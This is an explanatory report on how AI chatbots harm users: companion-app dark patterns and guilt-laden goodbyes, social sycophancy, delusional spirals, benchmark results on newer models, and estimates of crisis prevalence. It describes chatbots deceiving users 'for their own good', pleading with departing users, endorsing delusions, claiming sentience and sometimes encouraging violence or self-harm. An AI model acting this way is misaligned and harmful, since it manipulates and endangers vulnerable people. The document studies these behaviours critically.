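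The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own good. This looks like evidence of intent in the sense Carroll and colleagues describe. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

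All the users in the experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance how they would respond. The experiments therefore show that training on approval can lead a chatbot to target vulnerable people if such people reward harmful replies and the chatbot can recognise them. They don't measure how many real users fit that description. Chai's reward model also read part of the conversation before scoring a reply, so in principle it could have learned that different replies keep different people talking, but it is unknown whether it did.

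### Design outside the conversation

Companies can also exploit users' attachment through menus, prices and notifications. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as they were in November 2025. A researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use and a paid subscription, and two team members annotated the recordings for each app, finding 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 withheld or distorted information and 100 skewed the user's choices, typically with a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X for declining.

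Buttons like that are common across the internet, but other features depend on the simulated relationship. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign the relationship a level, and reaching a new one can unlock greater "intimacy" with the character. Replika shows the companion in the background of the subscription page and has it react happily when the user buys it something. The app also keeps a diary of what the companion supposedly did while the user was away. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

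The researchers also told each companion they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's asked why they would do such a thing, and Replika's also asked why. HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful and then walked away, while Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression. These are single replies, so they cannot show how often each app responds this way, but they fit what De Freitas and colleagues found with ordinary goodbyes.

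The total of 276 is a count of design features, not a measure of harm. A notification that is on by default counts as much as a misleading price. The annotators sometimes disagreed about where ordinary marketing ends, and a long walkthrough of a complicated app gives them more to count. Rauh and colleagues studied only the first stages of use, though they argue that these shape what comes later.

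### The argument from enjoyment

Companies can reply that people stay because they enjoy it. A good novel also keeps readers up past midnight, and its author may have ended a chapter on a cliffhanger to keep them reading. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back. Chai's users gave the top rating of four stars to 84% of the messages they rated. It would be condescending to treat all of that enjoyment as a sign that something is wrong.

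Enjoyment does not seem to explain the extra time people spend chatting after a chatbot's manipulative goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,160 people, comparing a hint at something unsaid with a neutral reply. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but both groups rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at about 57. The hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect did not depend on a growing friendship.

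Chai's own tests are a further hint that people do not keep chatting only because they like the replies. A reward model trained to pick four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which could be chance. Another, trained on whether users kept chatting, lengthened them by 51%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the app asked for ratings on only 5% of replies and almost all the ratings were high, so the first model had little to learn from.

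An app that hints at news when it has none tricks the user, who finds out only by staying. Curiosity itself is no more sinister than enjoyment, and novelists rely on it when they write cliffhangers, but they have written the next chapter that the reader is waiting for.

It is fairer to judge an engaging product by asking its users what they want from it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and later whether they approve of how it has changed them. Outsiders have little reason to object if a user wants to talk to her AI companion for an hour a night and does. If she wants twenty minutes but regularly spends an hour, her enjoyment is not enough to show that the product serves her well. However, a company that earns money from the other forty minutes may not want to know what she would prefer, and a user may come to approve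 of habits that the app encouraged.

Flourish, one of the companion apps in the audit, did not manipulate departing users, as De Freitas and colleagues had predicted. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning a company with a formal social purpose as well as a commercial one, and unlike the other five apps it sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. The result is good evidence that language models do not inevitably plead with users to stay. It is weaker evidence that commercial pressure causes the pleading in other apps, because Flourish is only one app and also differs from the others in purpose and character. The other five all had reasons to keep people talking, yet their rates of manipulation ranged from 13.5% to 59%, so their designers evidently had some choice.

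De Freitas proposes that companies keep the features that comfort people, such as constant availability and a sympathetic manner, and remove simulated distress, appeals to guilt and language about restraining the user. Conversations would probably become shorter, but companies might not lose many customers if the results of Chai's 30-day test apply more widely. In that test, people returned more reliably for replies they had not rejected than for replies that kept them talking.

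## Chatbots that agree with delusions and despair

Chai's users came back for replies they did not want to reject, and people seldom reject a reply that agrees with them. Agreement is usually harmless and often correct, but it becomes dangerous when a chatbot agrees with someone who wrongly believes that colleagues are plotting against him or that his family would be better off without him.

### Sycophancy, empathy and politeness

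Sycophancy is agreement or flattery regardless of merit. A single reply is often not enough to identify it, because the chatbot may have agreed only because the user was right. A better test is whether the chatbot would have agreed as readily if the user had believed the opposite.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when he walked into the office kitchen, and that this proves they want him sacked. If the chatbot replies, "That sounds like a horrible moment", it is showing empathy, because it acknowledges his feelings without saying whether he is right about the plot. If it says, "I may be missing something, but could they have been discussing something private?", it is politely disagreeing. "You've read them perfectly" is sycophantic, since the chatbot knows nothing about the colleagues. If it adds that it is the only one he can trust, it is manipulating him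 by using his fear to draw him closer.

Sycophancy and manipulation can overlap, because flattery may exploit a person's need for approval. But a chatbot can be sycophantic without steering the user toward a particular belief or action. It would have agreed just as warmly if the user had said that the colleagues were talking about football.

The same distinction applies to despair. If someone writes that they are a burden to everyone, a chatbot can acknowledge how painful that feels without agreeing.

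### Taking the user's side

Most early tests of sycophancy measured agreement with claims that anyone can check, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured approval of the user's own conduct, which they call social sycophancy. A chatbot can flatter users in this way even while contradicting them, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

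The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where readers had decided that the poster did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also approved of 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

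The much-quoted result that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than people do appears to be the average of those three figures. If so, it is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. Its size also depends on the Reddit posts, which were chosen so that human approval of the posters was zero. The rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the user, which were the majority. A typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

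Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effect on users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight turns, those who had received endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

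Another experiment varied the chatbot's tone. Warm, human-like wording did not significantly change how people judged the quarrel, but endorsement had a large effect. A company could therefore reduce sycophancy without making its chatbot cold.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may exist because criticism made people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found participants often took them as approval. They measured intentions right after the exchange, so how many of these quarrels ended differently is unknown.

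### How ratings reward agreement

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones and said they were more likely to use the chatbot again. Some described a chatbot as objective or fair when it had only echoed them.

Training on such preferences makes a chatbot more agreeable, even though no rater asked for flattery. Suppose raters choose an agreeable reply over a more accurate one 60% of the time. Under the formula given earlier, a reward model that fits those choices must score the agreeable reply about 0.4 points higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) is roughly 0.6. Training then shifts the chatbot towards the higher-scoring reply. Hired annotators often cannot check whether a confident reply is true. Users face a different problem when the reply they are rating is about themselves.

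On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th, and OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

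Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released the model based on that trial and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to finding the sycophancy because it relied on much the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

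### Five agreements

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. The chatbot's agreement alone can make the user more confident in those beliefs.

Imagine a user who thinks there is a 10% chance that she can predict earthquakes from the barking of dogs. She describes the idea to a chatbot, which agrees. The correct way to take account of this is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

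new odds = old odds × P(chatbot agrees | idea is true) / P(chatbot agrees | idea is false)

A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The user assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so each agreement doubles the odds.

| Agreements so far | Odds that the idea is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
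| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

Her arithmetic is right, but it rests on a wrong assumption. A chatbot that always agrees is as likely to agree with a false idea as with a true one, so the ratio is 1, and after five agreements she should still think the idea has a 10% chance of being true. Even an honest adviser who repeated the same opinion five times would not be giving her five separate pieces of evidence.

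Suppose instead that the chatbot flatters her 60% of the time and otherwise gives its honest opinion, which favors 80% of true ideas and 40% of false ones. Overall, it then agrees with 92% of true ideas and 76% of false ones. Each agreement should multiply her odds that the idea is true by only 1.21, and five independent agreements would raise the probability to about 22%.

The example leaves out most of what happens in a real conversation. She would build on each answer rather than repeat the same question, and by the fifth she might be asking which seismologist to write to. The example also leaves out anything that might count against the idea, such as a husband who laughs at it or an earthquake that the dogs slept through. It ignores hope, fear and lack of sleep, any of which could make agreement seem more convincing than it is. Nor is 78% confidence a delusion, which psychiatrists define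 as a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. Somebody who followed Bayes' rule would give up the idea once the dogs had failed often enough.

### A simulated spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) added one of the missing parts, the feedback between what users believe and what they say. Its simulated user starts undecided between two claims, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, usually the one she currently favours. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports or invents whatever best supports her last remark. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule but assumes the chatbot is always impartial.

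The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. With an impartial chatbot, this hardly ever happened. A chatbot that was sycophantic in every reply amplified whichever opinion the user voiced first. She became that sure of the false claim in half the conversations and just as sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons, in the other half. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies led the user to false certainty significantly more often than an impartial one.

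Chandra and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was to restrict the chatbot to true statements. This reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, because the chatbot could still pick facts that suited the user. Accurate citations therefore do not solve the problem. A study of the dangers of vaccines might cite many real allergic reactions and never mention the millions of people who had none.

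The second remedy, telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, also reduced the risk without removing it. Similarly, two real users kept spiralling into delusion even after they began to suspect their chatbots of flattery. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

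The result for informed users is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If a user starts out 50% sure of a false claim and knows exactly how often the chatbot flatters her, probability theory implies that she can become 99% sure of it in at most about one conversation in 99. The simulated user had to estimate the rate of flattery, which can make things worse, but the main danger is still to people who mistake flattery for an honest opinion. The simulated user, like the user in the simpler example, hears only from the chatbot.

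### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 4,761 real conversations for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The conversations came from 19 users who had reported psychological harm, or whose relatives had reported it. Some of these users responded to a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o in 81% of cases and GPT-5 in 12%.

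Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories. After a chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. When another user presented articles and acquaintances' accounts that cast doubt on AI sentience, the chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered. One of the 19 died by suicide, and the study does not establish what part the chatbot played.

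The team defined 28 behaviours and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash look for them in every message. Averaged across users, the chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

The 70% figure covers more than sycophancy as defined above. It includes reassurance and "reflective summaries", in which the chatbot restates what the user has said, and a good listener does both. The figure for grand significance comes closer to the definition, but Gemini applied that code too freely. When people checked a sample of messages, they confirmed only 4 of the 13 that Gemini had flagged. For claims of sentience they confirmed 13 of 14, so the 21.2% figure is much more reliable.

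Some of the behaviours tended to occur together. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds of the chatbot doing the same were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds of it claiming sentience were 3.9 times as high. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same stage. Romance may have kept people talking, or the most absorbed users may also have been the most romantic.

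The researchers checked by hand every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The table shows how often the chatbot responded in each way within the next three messages. One exchange can count in more than one column.

| The user expressed | Messages | Chatbot acknowledged the feelings | Chatbot discouraged harm | Chatbot encouraged or facilitated harm |
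|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 69 | 66.2% | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Thoughts of violence towards others | 82 | 59.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Moore and colleagues point out that talking about such thoughts can help people if it is done with care, so acknowledging the feelings is not a failure. The figures in the last column are alarming, but they are also among the least certain. The 9.9% corresponds to about seven messages. When people checked a sample, they agreed with only three of the ten replies that Gemini had flagged as facilitating self-harm, and three of the ten it had flagged for violence. The true rates may therefore be well below those in the table, though some of the cases are clear. In one, a user spoke of killing people at an AI company, which he blamed for the death of his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then endorsed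 retribution.

Published figures for this study conflict. Singh reported in *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*, an article based on the Financial Times's coverage, that chatbots supported violence in about 10% of responses. In the paper, that is roughly the rate for self-harm. The paper's text also conflicts with its charts. One sentence gives 17% for encouraging violence, perhaps through confusion with the 16.7% for discouraging it, and the introduction gives more than 80% for sycophancy. Moore and colleagues' online summary gives 33.3% for encouraging violence and 70% for sycophancy, which match the charts.

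### What a sample chosen for harm can show

According to Singh, OpenAI replied that the study covered a small group of people selected because they had reported harm or delusions. It said the results did not reflect typical use or the performance of its newest models. OpenAI had supported the research with access to its tools but did not necessarily agree with the conclusions.

The company is right about the selection, which was even stricter than its reply suggests. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so all 19 users in the study were bound to show them. Their logs therefore can't be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are.

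The study also has no comparison group. Chatbots might tell just as many unharmed users that their ideas will change the world, in which case flattery alone would not explain why these 19 people were harmed. Applying the same 28 codes to the conversations of unharmed users would help settle this.

A sample chosen for harm is still the right one for studying how chatbots respond when a user is losing touch with reality, because such moments would be rare in a random sample of conversations. In the logs, widely used chatbots endorsed delusions repeatedly and sometimes for months, so this behavior is not limited to small companion apps like the one that hosted Eliza, which never contradicted Pierre. Safeguards also failed in conversations where the danger was plain.

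### Newer models

Many of the same researchers later tested whether newer models would respond better. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 passages of up to 20 messages from 18 users' logs. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it generate the next reply, then repeated this for the user's later messages. They used GPT-5.1 to classify whether each reply showed a given behaviour, from a list of 16. The table shows four of these behaviours for some of the models, as percentages of the replies tested for each.

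| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Discouraged self-harm | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 | 20.6 |
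| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Every model endorsed fewer delusions than the original chatbots had, but that comparison makes the models look better than they are. The researchers had picked these passages because they contained this behaviour, so even the same model would probably do better on a second attempt. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and its rate fell from about 85% to 37% when the team ran it again. The original chatbots may also have had stored memories and hidden instructions that the test lacked. Comparing newer models with the second run of GPT-4o is a fairer way to measure progress.

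OpenAI's models have improved a great deal on that comparison. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, almost never endorsed a delusion and discouraged self-harm more than twice as often as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn the month before. The judge, GPT-5.1, is also an OpenAI model, so its ratings might be biased towards OpenAI's models, but that bias would be unlikely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points on its own.

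Progress has been uneven over time and across models. GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions in 18.5% of replies, and the newer GPT-4o did so twice as often. The rate for Google's Gemini Pro fell from 59.8% in version 2.5 to 32.1% in version 3.1, while the rate for its smaller Flash-Lite model rose from 47.7% to 61.9%. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, endorsed delusions in most of its replies. Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones.

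A model can also agree less with users and still do little to help those in despair. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model from Alibaba, endorsed few delusions but discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6% of replies.

Extra reasoning before the reply did not help much. It lowered GPT-5.4's score for delusional content by 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. A larger Qwen model often reasoned that it could play along because the conversation was fiction or role-play. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love had made it alive. These users had reported real delusions, so the model was wrong to treat their beliefs as a story.

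### Longer conversations

GPT-5.4's improvement shrank as conversations grew longer. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before a passage, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount.

Conversation length seems to matter in itself, because its effect remained after Moore and colleagues allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way. Imitation may explain part of the effect, since a long record of flattering replies makes another one more likely, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. Short tests are therefore a poor guide to the cases that cause most concern. The longest conversation in the 19 users' logs had 5,067 messages.

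The test may be too harsh because it places each model in a conversation that another chatbot has already steered. A model that had questioned the user's first strange claim might never have reached the passage. The test may also be too lenient, because the models had no memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The passages come from only 18 people, and Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe.

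OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the test, so its scores do not describe their latest products. A better test would let each model talk to a user from the first message and continue for hundreds more. Running this test on people prone to delusions could harm them, so researchers would probably have to simulate the users. Simulated users may not cling to a belief as real ones do.

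## Whether chatbots cause severe harm, and how often

Researchers can test whether a model agrees with a delusion, but such a test doesn't show how the agreement affects the user. Determining that requires comparing what happened to the user with what would have happened without it. Pierre's widow, Claire, made such a comparison when she told La Libre that without Eliza, he would still be alive.

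### The widow's claim as an argument

Claire's words can serve as the start of a larger argument, that the chatbot caused the death and a better one would have prevented it. The argument has three premises:

1. Pierre would not have died when he did if he had never talked to Eliza.
2. Eliza's replies made the difference, and not only the state he was already in.
3. A safer chatbot would have replied differently.

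The timing of Pierre's death supports the claim that his conversations with Eliza contributed to it. By Claire's account, his anxiety had been growing for about two years, but he talked to Eliza only in the last six weeks, when he did little else. Claire lived with him throughout, and the psychiatrist who saw him from time to time shared her view that the conversations contributed to his death.

But Pierre may have turned to Eliza because he was getting worse. Belga News Agency reports that Claire was already worried about his mental state before the intense conversations began. His decline could have led to both the conversations and his death, even if the conversations had no effect on him. His messages from the first few days might show how unwell he was by then, but the public has not seen them.

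The answer also depends on what we assume Pierre would have done without Eliza. He might have talked more to his wife, read alone about the collapse of society, or found another chatbot. Claire's claim is easiest to defend if it means only that he would not have died when he did. Even that would matter a great deal, because suicidal crises often pass.

Even if the conversations did lead to Pierre's death, the content of Eliza's replies might not have been the reason, since an absorbing app can take up time he would otherwise have spent sleeping or talking to his family. The best evidence that the content mattered is Pierre's remark, in the last exchange, that he had once been suicidal after a Bible verse he took as a sign from Eliza. He evidently gave its messages great authority. But the remark is also evidence of how unwell he was, because most people would not have taken a verse that way.

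His condition and the replies are not rival explanations. A fever can kill a patient with a weak heart who would have survived either one alone, and the doctor doesn't have to choose between them. Some invented numbers show what a joint cause would mean for one person. Of 10,000 men as unwell as Pierre, suppose that 50 would die by suicide over some period without a chatbot, and 80 if they talked to one like Eliza. The chatbot would account for 30 extra deaths, but nobody could tell which 30 of the 80 they were. For any one of the men who died, the chance that it had made the difference would be

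(80 − 50) / 80 = 37.5%.

If the chatbot had also saved some men, it would have to have caused more than 30 of the deaths, so the chance that it caused any one of them would be higher. If it saved nobody, it would have to more than double the risk for that chance to exceed one half. No study has measured these risks for any chatbot, so people who agree on every fact about Pierre can still reasonably disagree about what caused his death.

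There is much better evidence that a safer chatbot would have replied differently. Chai added a crisis message to its app within days of the story, and later models from other companies discourage self-harm more often than earlier ones. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians compared answers to difficult messages about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they judged, so experts do not always agree on the right reply.

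However, a better reply would have saved Pierre only if it had changed what he did next, and none of the three premises shows that it would have. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had suggested one, and some found the suggestion distressing. Text services staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but there is not enough evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Pierre had already been to a hospital, which sent him home. A chatbot might have helped him more by questioning his ideas in the first week than by giving him a phone number in the last, though nobody can know.

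### Sole cause, contributing cause and failure to prevent

Eliza is very unlikely to have been the sole cause of Pierre's death. He had already been through two years of growing despair, withdrawn from his family and visited an emergency department. Nothing in the record supports the idea that the conversations would have been enough to cause his death without these earlier troubles.

A contributing cause of a death is one without which the death would not have happened when it did, even though other causes were also needed. Doctors who know a patient well sometimes judge that a chatbot contributed to harm in this way. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state, but not as the primary cause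 of the psychosis. Eliza may well have been a contributing cause of Pierre's death. The published evidence makes that plausible but does not prove it.

Failure to prevent means the chatbot had a chance to reduce the danger and did not take it. The last exchange clearly shows this, whatever one thinks about the cause. VRT journalist Verheyden wrote that if the excerpt shows anything, it is that the chatbot did not stop the man, and he asked whether we should expect a chatbot to do so.

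Chai sold its chatbots as friends, and Eliza answered Pierre and asked him about his wish to die. It is reasonable to expect a company that offers such conversations to plan for users who talk about suicide. We would not expect this of a notebook maker, although a person can write the same words in a notebook, because a notebook does not reply. Chai can be criticized for failing to plan for this even if a better reply would not have saved Pierre.

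### Why counting deaths cannot settle the matter

One could try to find out whether chatbots cause suicides by counting the users who die. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be

1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 deaths a year,

even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. About 1,700 of these deaths would fall in any given week. If all the users talked to a chatbot weekly, all of those who died would have done so within days of their death, purely by coincidence.

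The same calculation works for a single app. Fox News reported in 2023 that Chai had 5 million users. At the worldwide rate, about 450 of them would die by suicide in a year, and about 50 in any six weeks. A Chai user's death is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the app. Pierre's case is worth studying because of what Eliza wrote to him.

If chatbots raised the number of deaths among a billion users by 1%, the yearly count would rise from 90,000 to 90,900. Chance alone makes a count of 90,000 vary by roughly 300 in either direction (the square root of 90,000), so an increase of 900 could in theory be detected. But researchers would have to estimate the number of deaths without chatbots to well within 1%, and they can't, because users differ from the world's population in age, country and health.

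A small group of unwell users could change the total by more than the chatbots did. If 1% of the billion users had ten times the average risk for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and the rest had the average risk, the expected number would be about 98,000 instead of 90,000. Such groups probably exist. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a mental health support chatbot, found that the chatbot's users screened positive for suicide risk more often than patients in other online care or ordinary outpatient care. Most of those who screened positive were already receiving psychiatric care. All the participants had jobs and health insurance, so the rate among users in general could be higher.

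A total also combines lives lost and lives saved. If chatbots caused 900 deaths and prevented 900 others, the total would not change, despite the harm to the people who died and their families.

Chatbots are unlikely to have a large effect on the average user's risk of suicide, because such an effect would probably have been noticed. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly chatbot users in the United States grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million by December 2025, though some people may be counted more than once. If 243 million Americans used chatbots and this raised their risk of suicide by half, the national number of suicides would have risen by about a third. No one has reported an increase of that size. However, a serious effect on a small group could easily go unnoticed.

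### Cases that nobody sees

Looking only at known cases, on the other hand, can miss harm because conversations with chatbots are private. Pierre's family found his because he had saved them on his phone and computer. The parents of Sophie Rottenberg, a young American woman, had supported her and taken her to doctors, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her mother noticed that she was often on her phone in the mornings but did not suspect that she was spending hours with ChatGPT.

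Rottenberg had mostly used the chatbot for everyday tasks, such as finding recipes, editing her CV and choosing a name for a puppy. She had also told it to act as a therapist called Harry, using instructions shared on Reddit. A relative who read only a few of the conversations could easily have missed the important ones.

Doctors have the same difficulty. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they told it. If nobody looks at the conversation, a death in which a chatbot played a part will look like any other. The known cases could be a small fraction of the real number, but many of them could also be coincidences. The first error would make the count too low and the second too high, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

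### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

Researchers who study a large random sample of conversations don't have to wait for someone to report a case. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, using about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, during the study. The researchers used software that summarises conversations without showing them to anyone. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

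The team looked for "disempowerment", where a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not fit their own values. The most relevant part here is reality distortion. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation's *potential* to distort the user's beliefs as none, mild, moderate or severe. It rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as severe, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

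By a separate measure, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user's beliefs had actually become distorted. Some users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships.

Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are listening to him through the boiler, and the chatbot replies that the evidence confirms it. That conversation has severe potential for distortion, even if he is joking or does not believe the answer. If he later writes that he understands everything and has confronted the neighbours, that message is evidence of actual distortion.

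The researchers looked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential for reality distortion, so the 63% obtained by dividing 0.048 by 0.076 is not the share of severe conversations that did damage. Elsewhere the paper describes 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If these all came from the 1.5 million, about one in ten showed signs of actual distortion.

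Both percentages depend heavily on how well one model can judge another's conversations. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model could meet it while rating every moderate conversation as severe, which would greatly inflate the number of severe cases. Other errors would make the figures too low. The first filter removed slightly more than 10% of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the team's measures, and a user who acts on a false belief may never mention it to Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore think 0.048% is probably a lower bound. That seems likely but not certain, since some users may have held the belief before Claude agreed with it.

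The paper also estimates that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them (0.076%) would have severe potential for distortion and 48,000 would show signs of actual distortion. These figures count conversations rather than people, and one person can have many. The 19 users in the study of delusional spirals described earlier had 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 each.

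Claude's rates may also not apply to other chatbots. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for company could have much higher rates, or lower ones if its model is more likely to disagree with users.

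The figure for actual distortion includes users who lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal danger, but also users who cancelled a subscription, so even this figure does not measure severe harm as most people would understand it. The researchers did not follow anyone after the conversation, so the study does not show how many people needed hospital care or died. The study gives the best available estimate of how often a leading chatbot strongly encourages a false belief, which is a risk factor for severe harm.

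Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and a change in who was giving ratings could explain it. Users gave these potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's figures from October 2025 instead measure how many users appear to be in trouble. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

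The numbers are alarming, but they don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. They include people who were suicidal before they opened the app and people who decided to call a friend because of the conversation. Finding out whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of people in crisis would require the rate among similar people who don't use it, which OpenAI did not provide.

The figures are also uncertain because such conversations are rare. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 out of a million users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is 999 people. It would flag 1,899 users, or 0.19%, when the true figure is 0.10%, and more than half of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected its estimates for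 such errors, and warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

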